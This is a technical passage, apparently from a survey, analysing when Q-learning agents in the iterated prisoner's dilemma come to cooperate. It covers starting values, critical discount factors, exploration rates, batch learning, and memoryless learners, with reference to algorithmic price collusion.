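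Pessimistic starting values lowered the share of runs that ended in cooperative strategies across the range of games. The boundary between games with and without cooperation did not move, but the share of cooperative runs rose less steeply there. In these simulations, starting values had more effect on how often learners cooperated than on which games allowed cooperation.

Each run lasted a million rounds, but the starting values still matter because learners rarely update some entries. If both learners defect except when exploring, and ε = 0.01 under the usual definition, a learner cooperates after mutual cooperation about once in eight million rounds. Most such runs would therefore end with that entry's starting value unchanged. At ε = 0.1, a learner would update the same entry about 125 times per run.

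Meylahn and Schäfer used their runs of 200 million rounds to measure how long this influence lasts. They tried ten sets of starting values, including the accurate values for each of the three equilibria, five random sets, one set with every value as high as possible and one with every value as low as possible. For each combination of α, ε and δ, they chose payoffs near the middle of the range where all three equilibria exist. They considered that the starting values no longer mattered if the share of time spent in each of the five most common strategy pairs differed by less than five percentage points between any two of the ten runs.

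The starting values had no lasting effect when the learning rate α and exploration rate ε were large, but they did when α and ε were small. The boundary between these two regions was sharp. The exploration rate needed to remove the effect of the starting values was roughly proportional to δ/α, where δ is the discount factor, so halving the learning rate required about twice as much exploration, and learners with a higher δ also needed more. At δ = 0.85 the boundary became blurred, because many pairs kept the same strategies for long periods and then switched.

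Meylahn and Schäfer also proved that if α is below a certain threshold, learners will keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy, whatever their starting values. No starting values can then trap them permanently. But with δ = 0.65 and a smallest value gap of 0.05, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.00000035, far below any learning rate in the simulations. With such slow updates, the effect of the starting values would also take far longer than 200 million rounds to fade.

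## Which payoffs and discount factors favour cooperation in the long run?

Starting values eventually stop influencing learners that explore and update enough. These learners keep moving between cooperation and defection, and the payoffs and the discount factor δ largely determine where they spend most of their time. Meylahn and Schäfer derived a formula for the δ above which learners should spend more time on cooperative strategies than on defection.

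### Why learning never settles

Because both learners explore at a constant rate, each keeps encountering the other's random moves. The learning rate α is also constant, so a prediction error of a given size changes an estimate as much after a billion rounds as after ten. The estimates could converge if α shrank over time. With α constant, a long enough series of random moves will reverse the order of two estimated values, and the learner will change its strategy.

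The strategies at the end of a run therefore depend partly on when the run stops, so occupation time is the more natural measure. Meylahn and Schäfer add an economic reason to prefer it. Pricing programs have to keep exploring because markets change, and the harm to customers depends on both how high prices are and how long they stay high.

As mentioned earlier, Meylahn and Schäfer proved that learners with a small enough α keep returning to all pairs of best-reply strategies. The proof works because exploration can imitate any behaviour:

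1. Both players explore, so any sequence of K rounds can occur, with a probability of at least (ε/2)^(2K).
2. In some of these sequences, the other player appears to follow a particular strategy, whatever its own Q-values favour.
3. Let D be the smallest gap between the accurate values of the two actions, over all states and all strategies of the other player. Once all of a learner's estimates are within D/2 of the accurate values, it plays the best reply.
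4. The probability that some estimate is still further off is at most (2/D) × [(1 − α(1 − δ))^K + (32δ/(1 − δ)) × √(α/(2 − α))]. A longer sequence removes the first term, but only a small α shrinks the second.
5. Every new block of K rounds offers at least the same chance, so the event recurs forever.

The published proof requires the bound in step 4 to be below 1, but it should be below 1/2 for each player, because both have to learn at the same time. This correction makes the threshold for α about four times smaller. The theorem still holds, because it is only about whether some threshold exists.

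The theorem doesn't establish how often the learners visit each pair. With δ = 0.65 and D = 0.05, K must be at least 30 million rounds, so the guaranteed probability per block has millions of zeros after the decimal point.

Meylahn and Schäfer make the stronger conjecture that, for small enough α, the share of time in each strategy pair converges to a single long-run distribution, whatever the starting values. Their suggested proof needs a smoothness condition, under which a slight change in the current Q-values only slightly changes the probability of any later outcome. They write that it is unclear whether this condition holds, but it fails because the payoffs are fixed. Each round has four possible outcomes, so the learners can move from any given Q-values to only four new sets of values. From slightly different Q-values, they reach four different sets. The conjecture may still be true,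 but it needs another proof. Random noise in the payoffs would probably remove this problem.

### Comparing the weakest points

Meylahn and Schäfer predict which strategy dominates by comparing win-stay, lose-shift with always defect. They leave out grim trigger because exploration soon turns a grim-trigger pair into a defecting one. They judge each strategy's stability by the smallest gap, across states, between the two actions' values.

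For always defect, the gap is the same in every state. A learner that cooperates loses P − S if the other player defects and T − R if the other player cooperates by accident, and its action has no effect on later rounds. The gap is

(1 − ε/2)(P − S) + (ε/2)(T − R).

For win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap occurs after CC and DD. It is the Q-learning margin from the previous section, with ε now in the usual definition:

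δ(1 − ε)[(1 − ε/2)(R − P) − (ε/2)(T − S)] − [(1 − ε/2)(T − R) + (ε/2)(P − S)].

Setting the two gaps equal and moving the immediate gain from defecting (the second square bracket) to the other side gives a sum in which the exploration terms cancel, leaving (T − R) + (P − S). The critical discount factor is therefore

δ = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

Without exploration, this simplifies to

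δ = (T − R)/(R − P) + (P − S)/(R − P).

The first term is the threshold above which win-stay, lose-shift is stable. The second is the loss from being exploited, P − S, relative to the benefit of mutual cooperation. A lower S makes defecting players less likely to try cooperating, but it doesn't weaken win-stay, lose-shift when nobody explores.

The next table gives both thresholds for T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0.

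| ε | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable above δ = | It is more stable than always defect above δ = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.45, for example, the smallest gap is 0.054 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.105 for always defect, so cooperation is stable but defection should last longer. At δ = 0.7, the gap for win-stay, lose-shift rises to 0.19, while the gap for always defect is still 0.105. A higher δ strengthens cooperation without weakening defection, because a player cannot influence an opponent that always defects.

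Geng and colleagues use the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b. Both the temptation T − R and the loss from being exploited, P − S, therefore equal c. Without exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is stable when δ > c/(b − c). The new boundary, above which it is more stable than defection, is twice as high, at 2c/(b − c). Sufficiently patient players can therefore sustain the strategy if b > 2c, but it can be more stable than defection only if b > 3c.

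### Four payoffs, one number

The boundary depends on the payoffs only through the ratio

g = (R − P)/(T − S),

which is the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection as a share of the whole payoff range. In terms of g, the critical discount factor is

δ = 2(1 − g) / {(1 − ε)[(2 − ε)g − ε]}.

Raising the temptation T therefore has the same predicted effect as lowering S by the same amount, and raising P is predicted to reduce cooperation as much as lowering R by the same amount. The table gives the smallest g at which cooperation should dominate.

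| ε | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 | δ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Even extremely patient learners need g above one half. The three games that Kasberger and colleagues took from experiments with people (T = 50, P = 25, S = 12) have g = 0.18, 0.39 and 0.61 for R = 32, 40 and 48. By this rule, only the game with R = 48 could favour cooperation among learners that never stop exploring.

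### Does the boundary predict what learners do?

Meylahn and Schäfer fixed T = 1 and S = 0. They tested 19 values of R from 0.525 to 0.975, 20 values of P from 0.025 to 0.5, four values of δ from 0.55 to 0.85, and three values each of α and ε from 0.1 to 0.2, which gives 13,680 settings. They ran each setting from ten different starts, with 200 million rounds per run.

The study tracked five pairs in which both players use the same strategy: win-stay, lose-shift; always defect; grim trigger; always cooperate; and cooperate only after mutual defection. Together, these pairs took up an average of 77–90% of the time, depending on α and ε. The last two are not equilibria, but each is a best reply to some other strategy. They do best when R is close to T because the game then resembles a Stag Hunt, in which both would be equilibria.

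A setting counted as cooperative if pairs using always cooperate, win-stay-lose-shift, or cooperation only after mutual defection accounted for more than half of the tracked time. The boundary is used to predict whether each setting is "cooperative" or "defecting", and the F1 score measures how good these predictions are. For "cooperative", F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "cooperative" predictions that are right, and recall, the share of cooperative settings that are correctly predicted, so it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "cooperative" and "defecting".

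If 30 of 100 settings are cooperative and a rule classifies 28 as cooperative, 25 of them correctly, it misclassifies eight settings. Its F1 score is 0.86 for cooperation and 0.94 for defection, so its macro F1 is 0.90.

The boundary scored between 0.91 and 0.92 at all nine combinations of α and ε. It contains no fitted constants, and shifting it in either direction along R, P or δ lowered the score. That drop is stronger evidence for the boundary than the high score, because a boundary in only roughly the right place could also score fairly well. Meylahn and Schäfer did not compare the boundary with other rules, such as the threshold at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable.

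The prediction became less accurate as δ rose. It depends on R and P only through their difference, so the predicted boundary between cooperation and defection is a straight line when R is plotted against P. In the simulations the boundary was curved, and more so at high δ, so R − P does not fully summarise the two payoffs. Accuracy was also lower for slow learners that rarely explore, at 0.85 for α = ε = 0.05 and 0.82 for α = ε = 0.025. Many of those runs still depended on their starting values, so they provide little evidence about long-run behaviour.

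As noted at the start, the score also depends on how cooperation is defined. The table adds two definitions to the earlier comparison:

| A setting counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategies have more than half of the tracked time | about 0.9 |
| Mutual defection takes up less than half of all rounds | about 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation takes up at least half of all rounds | 0.6–0.7 |
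| Mutual cooperation is more than half as common as under constant win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7–0.9 |

Exploration partly explains the low score in the third row. At ε = 0.2, two players who always use win-stay, lose-shift both cooperate only 67% of the time. If they defect whenever they are not using it, they have to use it about 75% of the time to reach 50% mutual cooperation. A setting can therefore easily fail the 50% test even when its players use a cooperative strategy most of the time.

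Correcting for this, as in the last row, closes only part of the difference. The rest comes from rounds in which only one player cooperates. The two players take each role about equally often, so neither exploits the other in the long run. By taking turns, each averages about 0.5 a round, which is at least the payoff from mutual defection at every P in the grid. Meylahn and Schäfer use this to justify counting such rounds as cooperative. A regulator might agree, because a market in which one seller keeps prices high is not fully competitive. But the boundary is a poor guide for a designer who wants two programs to cooperate reliably, which would need a stricter test.

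### An earlier boundary from population dynamics

Schaefer had already looked for a boundary by a different route, using a model of evolving populations. Imagine a large population in which some players use grim trigger and the rest always defect. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average. If the share using grim trigger is above a tipping point p*, the strategy takes over, and if it is below p*, it dies out. With payoffs scaled so that T = 1 and P = 0,

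p* = −(1 − δ)S / [R − (1 − δ)(1 + S)].

Experimental economists call this number sizeBAD and use it to predict whether people will cooperate. It equals one half when δ = 1 − g, so at that point it depends on the same payoff ratio as the newer boundary. Without exploration, the newer boundary is (1 − g)/g, which is always higher than 1 − g.

Schaefer pictures the population as a ball on a hill whose top is at p*. It can roll down towards full cooperation or full defection, and the height it loses on each side is the "energy" pulling it that way. Cooperative strategies should start to appear among Q-learners when

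(energy towards cooperation)/(energy towards defection) = [δ/(1 − δ)] × K(α) × ε.

Here K(α) is a correction estimated separately for each learning rate α and is unrelated to batch size. It rises from about 31 at α = 0.01 to 333 at α = 0.05 and 1,430 at α = 0.1. Faster learning and more exploration therefore both make cooperation harder to reach.

Schaefer argues that the energy ratio contains information that sizeBAD leaves out. Working out the two energies shows that it doesn't, because the ratio is

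(1 − p*)³(1 + p*) / [p*³(2 − p*)],

which depends on p* alone. What the rule adds to sizeBAD is the factor δ/(1 − δ) and the correction for α and ε.

For example, in the game with T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, p* is 0.105 at δ = 0.6, so the energy ratio is about 358. At α = ε = 0.1, the critical value is 1.5 × 1,430 × 0.1, or about 214. The ratio is above this value, so the rule predicts cooperation. At δ = 0.5, the ratio is 80 and the critical value is 143, so the rule predicts defection.

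The simulations covered 150,000 settings: ten values each of α, ε, δ and R, with fifteen values of S for each combination. Schaefer ran 100 games of a million rounds at each setting and recorded the share that ended in cooperative strategies. Where δ + R was at least 1.5 on the scaled payoffs, this share rose steeply near the predicted boundary. Win-stay, lose-shift appeared first, and always cooperate tended to replace it further into the cooperative region.

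Schaefer estimated K(α) from the same simulations, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Even after this fitting, the typical error in the energy ratio was a factor of three to four. The boundary was blurred closer to the point where grim trigger stops being an equilibrium. Some settings with low α had cooperation rates near 100% where the rule predicted defection. Pairs in which both players used the same strategy (win-stay lose-shift, always cooperate, or cooperate only after mutual defection) don't account for these cases, so the two players must mostly have ended up with different strategies. Schaefer doesn't explain why, but slow learners may not have finished learning after a million rounds.

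Schaefer also applied the energy rule to people, without the correction for α and ε, using 24 combinations of payoffs and δ from laboratory experiments. Cooperation rates among people correlated above 0.8 with those among Q-learners under similar conditions. The experiments provide little evidence on whether the energy rule is better than sizeBAD, because the two rules disagreed about only one combination. In that experiment, fewer than half of the 20 participants cooperated, as the energy rule predicted.

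The main simulations behind the two boundaries share only one combination of settings, α = ε = 0.1. The table gives the critical δ under each rule at these settings, with payoffs scaled so that T = 1 and P = 0.

| R | S | Meylahn and Schäfer | Schaefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.2 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | −1 | no δ suffices | 0.95 |

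The rules nearly coincide in two of these games and differ widely in the other three. They measure different things, since Schaefer started learners with optimistic values and looked at their strategies after a million rounds. They also differ in principle for very patient learners. As δ approaches 1, p* approaches zero, so the energy rule predicts cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma if the players are patient enough. But win-stay, lose-shift is unstable at every δ if T + P is at least 2R, so the prediction can't be right for that strategy. Schaefer never tested such a game, because R was always above 0.5 on the scaled payoffs. The newer boundary has better support for long-run behaviour at constant α and ε.

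### Where the boundary fails

Cooperation is difficult in the harsher of Barfuss and Meylahn's two games (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.2), where g = 0.59. Under the newer boundary, the critical δ is 0.70 without exploration and 0.90 at ε = 0.1. It exceeds 1 above ε ≈ 0.14, reaching 1.20 at ε = 0.2, so defection should dominate there however patient the learners are.

Yet Barfuss and Meylahn list ε = 0.2 among the settings that produced high cooperation with batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds and δ = 0.99. They describe both games together, so the size of the mismatch in the harsher game is uncertain.

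Their learners use Expected SARSA, which makes win-stay, lose-shift somewhat more stable than Q-learning does. Repeating the derivation for that rule gives

δ = (T + P − R − S) / [(1 − ε)²(R − P)].

At ε = 0.2 this is 1.09, which is still above 1, so the update rule explains only part of the mismatch.

A more important difference is noise. The boundary compares how far the values must move before a learner changes its strategy, but not how much they fluctuate. Meylahn and Schäfer justify this on the grounds that the exploration rate is the same in every equilibrium, but they acknowledge that the fluctuations also depend on the payoffs.

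In the one-shot Stag Hunt that Geng and colleagues analysed, noise in the learners' estimates can outweigh the payoff gap. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the gap is 1 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, which by itself favours defection. But a defector that tries cooperating gets either 4 or 0, while a cooperator that tries defecting gets either 3 or 2, so the defector's estimate of the other action is four times as noisy. By their formulas for large batches and rare exploration, learners leave defection more often than cooperation.

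The same reasoning applies to the batch learners. For K = 4,096 and δ = 0.99, the next table shows each strategy's smallest gap divided by the typical sampling error of that gap in one batch. This error is calculated from the number of samples and the variance of their targets. When the ratio is low, noise can easily reverse the learner's preference.

| Game | ε | Boundary predicts | Win-stay, lose-shift: gap/error | Always defect: gap/error | Batch learners |
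|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1.5 | 0.2 | Defection | 4.5 | 1.2 | High cooperation |
| T = 1.5 | 0.3 | Defection | 0.8 | 1.9 | Little cooperation |
| T = 1.25 | 0.2 | Cooperation | 12 | 1.3 | High cooperation |
| T = 1.25 | 0.3 | Defection | 7.4 | 1.9 | Little cooperation |

In the first row, always defect has the larger gap, but its sampling error is about five times as large because it has so few samples of cooperating after CC. Accounting for sampling error reverses the prediction, which then matches the simulations. The prediction that accounts for sampling error is also correct in the second row.

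The last row is the exception because the ratios favour cooperation but the learners cooperated little. The ratios and the boundary concern the share of time in the very long run, and 488 updates are probably too few for many pairs to leave defection, even if those that left would not return to it.

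## How long does cooperation take to appear?

Whether a pair can leave defection within 488 updates depends on how fast its learners' action values change. The values of actions a learner repeats change at a very different speed from those of actions it rarely tries.

### Two speeds of learning

If both players keep defecting, the target for defecting after DD is P + δQ(DD, D), which includes the value being updated. If that value is too high by some amount, the target is too high by δ times that amount, so each update removes only a fraction α(1 − δ) of the error. At α = 0.1, the error halves in about 17 rounds when δ = 0.6 and in about 350 rounds when δ = 0.98.

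A rarely tried action usually leads to a state where the learner chooses a different action, so the update target doesn't depend on the value being updated. Each update therefore removes the full fraction α of the error, and at α = 0.1 seven updates halve it. But at ε = 0.01, the learner takes its less valued action only once in 200 visits to a state, so seven updates require about 1,400 visits. Most states also occur rarely. The table gives the average number of rounds between samples when both players always defect.

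| Entry | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect after DD | 1 | 1.2 |
| Cooperate after DD | 200 | 22 |
| Cooperate after CD | 40,000 | 420 |
| Cooperate after CC | 8,000,000 | 8,000 |

Raising the exploration rate tenfold makes the last entry a thousand times as frequent. This slower process is why cooperation takes so long to appear in most simulations. The two players with a shared table needed only 23 rounds because their optimistic starting values made exploration unnecessary. The theorem of Bertrand and colleagues, which puts the wait at order 1/α, applies only to optimistic starting values of this kind.

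### A million rounds online, a hundred thousand in batches

Barfuss and Meylahn report that their online learners took on the order of a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, while their batch learners took on the order of 100,000. They call the batch learners' speed remarkable because a batch learner can change its strategy only once per batch.

| | Online | Batches, T = 1.5 | Batches, T = 1.25 |
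|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size K | 1 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| α | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ε | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| δ | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rounds | about 1,000,000 | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Updates in that time | 1,000,000, of one entry each | 24, of the whole table | 49, of the whole table |

Twenty-four updates are enough to change a strategy completely, since two updates at α = 0.3 halve the gap to a fixed target. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because α, ε and δ also differ. Exploration alone could account for the tenfold difference, because two players who always defect will both cooperate by accident in the same round 100 times as often at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 0.01.

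Batching by itself probably slows learning. Because Barfuss and Meylahn's second table weights all samples in a batch equally, a learner that repeats one action in one state for 4,096 rounds removes only about 8% of the error in that table. The error in the acting table then takes about 27 batches, or 110,000 rounds, to halve. An online learner with the same α and δ would halve its error in about 230 rounds. Batch learners can still cooperate before their values are accurate, because their choices depend on the difference between the two actions' values, and most of the remaining error is common to both.

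Batches let a learner take large steps and explore often, which speeds up learning, because they average out the other player's accidental defections. An online learner with the batch run's α, ε and δ would soon stop cooperating, even if it started with accurate values for win-stay, lose-shift in the game with T = 1.5. After mutual cooperation, it would value cooperating 0.32 more than defecting, but a single accidental defection by the other player would lower the value of cooperating by 0.60, and such accidents happen once in 20 rounds on average. At the settings of the actual online run, the difference is 0.46 and each accident lowers the value of cooperating by 0.22. It would take three accidents in quick succession to reverse the preference, and the other player has only one in 200 rounds on average. An online learner therefore needs small steps or little exploration to keep cooperating,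 and both slow its learning.

The online pairs that began by defecting must have escaped without a sample of cooperating after CC, which comes once in eight million rounds. They may have done so by forgetting. At the online settings, an always-defecting learner's accurate value for defecting after DD is 0.33, all of it from the other player's accidental cooperation. If the other player doesn't cooperate by accident for about 440 rounds, the learner's estimate falls below 0.12, the value of cooperating, and the learner tries cooperating. The chance of going that long without an accident is about 11%, so it will happen many times in a million rounds. If both players try cooperating at the same time, each gets 1 instead of 0, and cooperation can begin.

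### The price of speed

Barfuss and Meylahn compared speeds across their grid of batch sizes, learning rates and exploration rates by recording when 40% of the 1,000 runs at each setting were using win-stay, lose-shift. Some settings never reached 40% within the two million rounds.

Cooperation consistently took longer to appear at the lowest exploration rate discussed, ε = 0.03, than at intermediate rates. Larger learning rates made it appear sooner throughout the range, but some of them also lowered the final level of cooperation. Cooperation appears sooner with a larger α because errors shrink in fewer rounds. With K = 4,096, halving an error takes more than 90,000 rounds at α = 0.03 and about 8,000 at α = 0.3.

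A threshold of 40% of runs cooperating is rather low for studying how noise helps, because up to 40–50% of starts lead to win-stay, lose-shift even without noise. The time to reach 40% may therefore mostly reflect how quickly these favourable starts reach cooperation. Pairs stuck in defection may take much longer. At α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and K = 4,096, the simultaneous switch to grim trigger described earlier happens only about once in 500,000 rounds. The time until 80% of runs cooperate would better measure how long pairs take to escape defection.

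The next table shows what a learner gains and loses by exploring more, for T = 1.5 and δ = 0.99. The second column shows the average number of rounds between samples of cooperating after CC when both players always defect. The third shows the smallest gap between the accurate values of the two actions under win-stay, lose-shift, and the last shows how often two players using that strategy both cooperate.

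| ε | Rounds between samples | Margin protecting cooperation | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 296,000 | 0.44 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 8,000 | 0.32 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0.03 | 54% |

More exploration makes cooperation appear sooner, but it also makes cooperation easier to disrupt and interrupts it more often. The combination that worked well earlier, with α and ε at 0.1 or 0.2 and batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds, also produced cooperation quickly.

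Which setting is better also depends on how long the learners will play. Suppose one pair starts cooperating after a million rounds at ε = 0.01, and another after 100,000 rounds at ε = 0.1. If both pairs use win-stay, lose-shift from then on, the first cooperates in 98% of rounds and the second in 82%. The first pair will have cooperated more in total only after about five and a half million rounds.

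These times are long for programs that learn in a real market. A program that sets a price every minute plays 100,000 rounds in about ten weeks and a million in nearly two years. At one price a day, 100,000 rounds take about 270 years. Barfuss and Meylahn therefore argue that designers and regulators should consider both whether an algorithm learns to cooperate and how fast. Training in a simulation first would avoid the wait, but the learned strategy would then have to work against whatever algorithm the rival uses. Barfuss and Meylahn also list this as a condition for practical use.

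### How long until the start no longer matters?

A pair of learners may cooperate early and still be far from its long-run behaviour. Meylahn and Schäfer tested which settings let a pair reach that behaviour within 200 million rounds. They combined 20 learning rates and 20 exploration rates, both from 0.01 to 0.20, with five discount factors from 0.65 to 0.85, and ran each of the 2,000 settings ten times from different starting values.

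The exploration rate needed to make the ten runs agree was roughly proportional to δ/α. The paper gives no constant for this rule, but it lists three settings of (α, ε) near the boundary at the higher discount factors: (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.1). The product of α and ε near the boundary must therefore be about 0.01 to 0.015 at those discount factors. By the same rule, a learner with α = 0.05 would need ε between 0.2 and 0.3. With α = 0.01, it would need an ε of at least 1, which means choosing entirely at random.

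The boundary may be sharp because the time a pair stays in an equilibrium grows exponentially as its updates become smaller, as it does in Geng and colleagues' formulas for the Stag Hunt. If a stay lasted 10,000 rounds at α = 0.1, it would then last about 100 million at α = 0.05. A small change in α can thus turn a run with thousands of switches into one with hardly any. At δ = 0.85, where many pairs switched only after long periods, even averages over 200 million rounds could be misleading.

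Short runs at low α and ε depend even more on their starting values, because learners rarely update some entries. If two learners with α = ε = 0.01 defect for a million rounds except when exploring, the starting value of cooperating after CD still has a weight of 78% in its final value. With α = ε = 0.1, it would have almost no weight, but the run would still depend on its starting values unless the pair had time to leave its first equilibrium and return to it several times.

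Schaefer kept the product of the learning and exploration rates at or below 0.01 and used runs only a two-hundredth as long as Meylahn and Schäfer's. The resulting cooperation rates therefore mainly reflect which strategies learners reach from a particular starting point within a million rounds, and comparing them with long-run predictions is risky.

The δ/α rule may not hold generally either. The highest discount factor in the scan was only 1.3 times the lowest, so other formulas might fit the dependence on δ equally well. Barfuss and Meylahn's online learners also seem to contradict the rule. The product of their α and ε was only 0.001, yet nearly all of their 1,000 random starts led to cooperation after about a million rounds. But their δ of 0.98 was outside the scan, and they didn't deliberately start any runs from accurate values for always defect. Defection might have lasted much longer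 in such runs.

### Did an early study stop too soon?

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) found that Q-learners all learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had difficulty when they played each other. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that the Q-learners playing each other had too few rounds and explored too little to reach high cooperation.

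*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996), the final report of the project that supported Crites, describes the experiments. The payoffs were T = 0.5, R = 0.3, P = 0.1 and S = 0, with δ = 0.95. Each pair played 300,000 rounds, and only the last 100 counted. Each type of pairing had 100 runs. Clear cooperation seldom emerged. Some pairs of table-based learners fell into lopsided cycles in which mutual cooperation alternated with one player exploiting the other.

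The learners chose actions by Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of taking the less valued action depends on the difference in value between the two actions and on a "temperature". A high temperature makes choices nearly random, and a low one makes the learner almost always take the action it values more. The temperature after n rounds was 5 × 0.999ⁿ, and exploration stopped completely once the temperature fell below 0.01, after about 6,200 rounds, or 2% of the run. With a slower schedule, which used 0.9999 in place of 0.999, exploration lasted about 62,000 rounds.

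Even those figures overstate the useful exploration, because the learners chose almost at random for much of the time. If the gap between the two actions' values stays constant, the probability of taking the worse action falls from 10% to 0.5% in 880 rounds under the faster schedule. Those probabilities correspond to ε values of 0.2 and 0.01, and later studies kept their learners in that range for a million rounds or more. Barto reports that the slower schedule tended to produce significantly more cooperation, which supports the view that exploration was too brief.

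The number of rounds is a weaker explanation, because the learners had more than 230,000 rounds left after exploration stopped under either schedule. With α = 0.2, one of the learning rates tested, the error in a repeated action's value halves every 69 rounds. Longer runs without longer exploration would therefore have changed very little.

Barfuss and Meylahn's explanation also leaves out the payoffs. In this game T + P equals 2R, so win-stay, lose-shift is not stable at any discount factor below 1. At δ = 0.95, a player who defects after mutual cooperation gets 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.595 over the next two rounds, compared with 0.585 for cooperating. The difference is small, but learners with accurate values would give up the strategy. Rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, the game has T = 2 and S = −0.5, which is harsher than either game that Barfuss and Meylahn simulated. More exploration could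 have led some pairs to grim trigger, which can sustain cooperation once exploration has stopped, but it could not have produced the robust cooperation of the later simulations.

Later Q-learners had an easier game. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011) used T = 5, R = 4, P = −2 and S = −3, and let the temperature fall towards 1 instead of 0, so exploration never stopped. They found that a high learning rate α and a low discount factor δ, combined with a suitable exploration schedule, increased cooperation. Both settings raise α(1 − δ), which speeds up the learning of repeated actions. Lowering the discount factor usually makes cooperation harder to sustain, but without exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is stable in this game whenever δ is above 1/6. A low discount factor could therefore speed up learning without making the cooperative equilibrium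 unstable.

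## What happens when the learners have no memory?

Most of the learners discussed so far could respond to the previous round, so they could use strategies such as win-stay, lose-shift. A learner without memory is in the same state every round and stores only two Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Neither player can make its next action depend on what the other just did, so defecting is always the better choice, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium however patient the players are.

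Learners with no memory should end up defecting if both settle on fixed behaviour. Each then faces an unchanging environment, where Q-learning finds the best reply, which is to defect. Sandholm and Crites's memoryless learners always learned to defect. In other simulations, memoryless learners don't settle, and they cooperate much of the time.

### How cooperation restarts

In this example, the payoffs are T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8, and α = 0.1. With δ = 0, each Q-value estimates an action's payoff in one round. Both players have been cooperating when player 1 defects once while exploring. The table shows what happens next if neither player explores again.

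| Round | Actions (player 1, player 2) | Player 1's values (cooperate, defect) | Player 2's values (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | 3.60, 3.50 | 3.60, 3.50 |
| 1 (the accident) | Defect, cooperate | 3.60, 3.53 | 3.42, 3.50 |
| 2 | Cooperate, defect | 3.42, 3.53 | 3.42, 3.53 |
| 3 | Defect, defect | 3.42, 3.38 | 3.42, 3.38 |
| 4 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3.44, 3.38 | 3.44, 3.38 |

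The accident makes player 2 switch to defecting, and player 2's defection then makes player 1 switch too. By the end of round 2 their values are identical. In round 3 both defect and earn only 2, which lowers the value of defecting. The value of cooperating doesn't change, because neither player cooperated. Both therefore switch back together, earn 3.6, and keep cooperating.

Cooperating with a defector earns 1.8, less than the 2 from mutual defection. But each learner has cooperated with a defector only once, so its estimate of the value of cooperating still mostly reflects earlier mutual cooperation. Later exploratory defections earn 3.8 and slowly raise the estimated value of defecting, until one of them sets off another brief collapse in cooperation. The players explore independently, but their estimates move together because each player's payoff depends on both actions. Banchio and Mantegazza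 call this spontaneous coupling in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*.

With α = 1, the same accident ends cooperation permanently. Each value is the last payoff from that action, say 3.6 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. After the accident, both players prefer to defect and do so for one round. Player 1 still values cooperating at 3.6, but player 2 values it at 1.8. Player 1 therefore cooperates alone and gets 1.8. One round later, both players value cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 2, so both keep defecting.

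### When exploration is very rare

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, Waltman and Kaymak (2006) worked out which outcome dominates in the long run, assuming no memory, a learning rate of 1, and exploration close to zero. They also set the discount factor δ to 0, since a memoryless learner's action cannot change its future state.

Without exploration, the players stay in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. One player's defection is enough to end mutual cooperation. Ending mutual defection requires both players to explore in the same round, because a player who cooperates alone gets S and goes back to defecting. The long-run outcome depends on which of these two changes is rarer.

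Under ε-greedy exploration, both events are as likely as they are for two grim-trigger players, so these players also cooperate only about ε/4 of the time. This share approaches zero as ε does, so defection prevails whatever the payoffs are.

Boltzmann exploration gives a different answer because larger mistakes are less likely. At a low temperature, the chance of choosing the worse action is roughly exp(−gap/temperature), where the gap is the difference between the two Q-values. Leaving cooperation requires one mistake with a gap of R − P. Leaving defection requires two mistakes, each with a gap of P − S. As the temperature approaches zero, cooperation therefore wins if

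R − P > 2(P − S)

and defection wins if the inequality is reversed. The temptation T does not appear, because a cooperating player's value for defecting is P, left over from the last round of mutual defection.

At a temperature of 0.5, with payoffs T = 10, R = 9, P = 1 and S = 0, the players almost always cooperate, because they leave defection about once in 70 rounds and cooperation about once in 4.4 million. If R is 6 and P is 3 instead, they almost always defect, because they leave defection about once in 160,000 rounds and cooperation about once in 200.

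Waltman and Kaymak then relaxed the assumptions about α and exploration. They ran each setting 50 times, for 500,000 rounds per run, with an exploration rate that started high and decreased over time. The table gives the number of runs in which both players cooperated in the last round, with T = 10 and S = 0 throughout. Each cell lists the results for α = 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, in that order.

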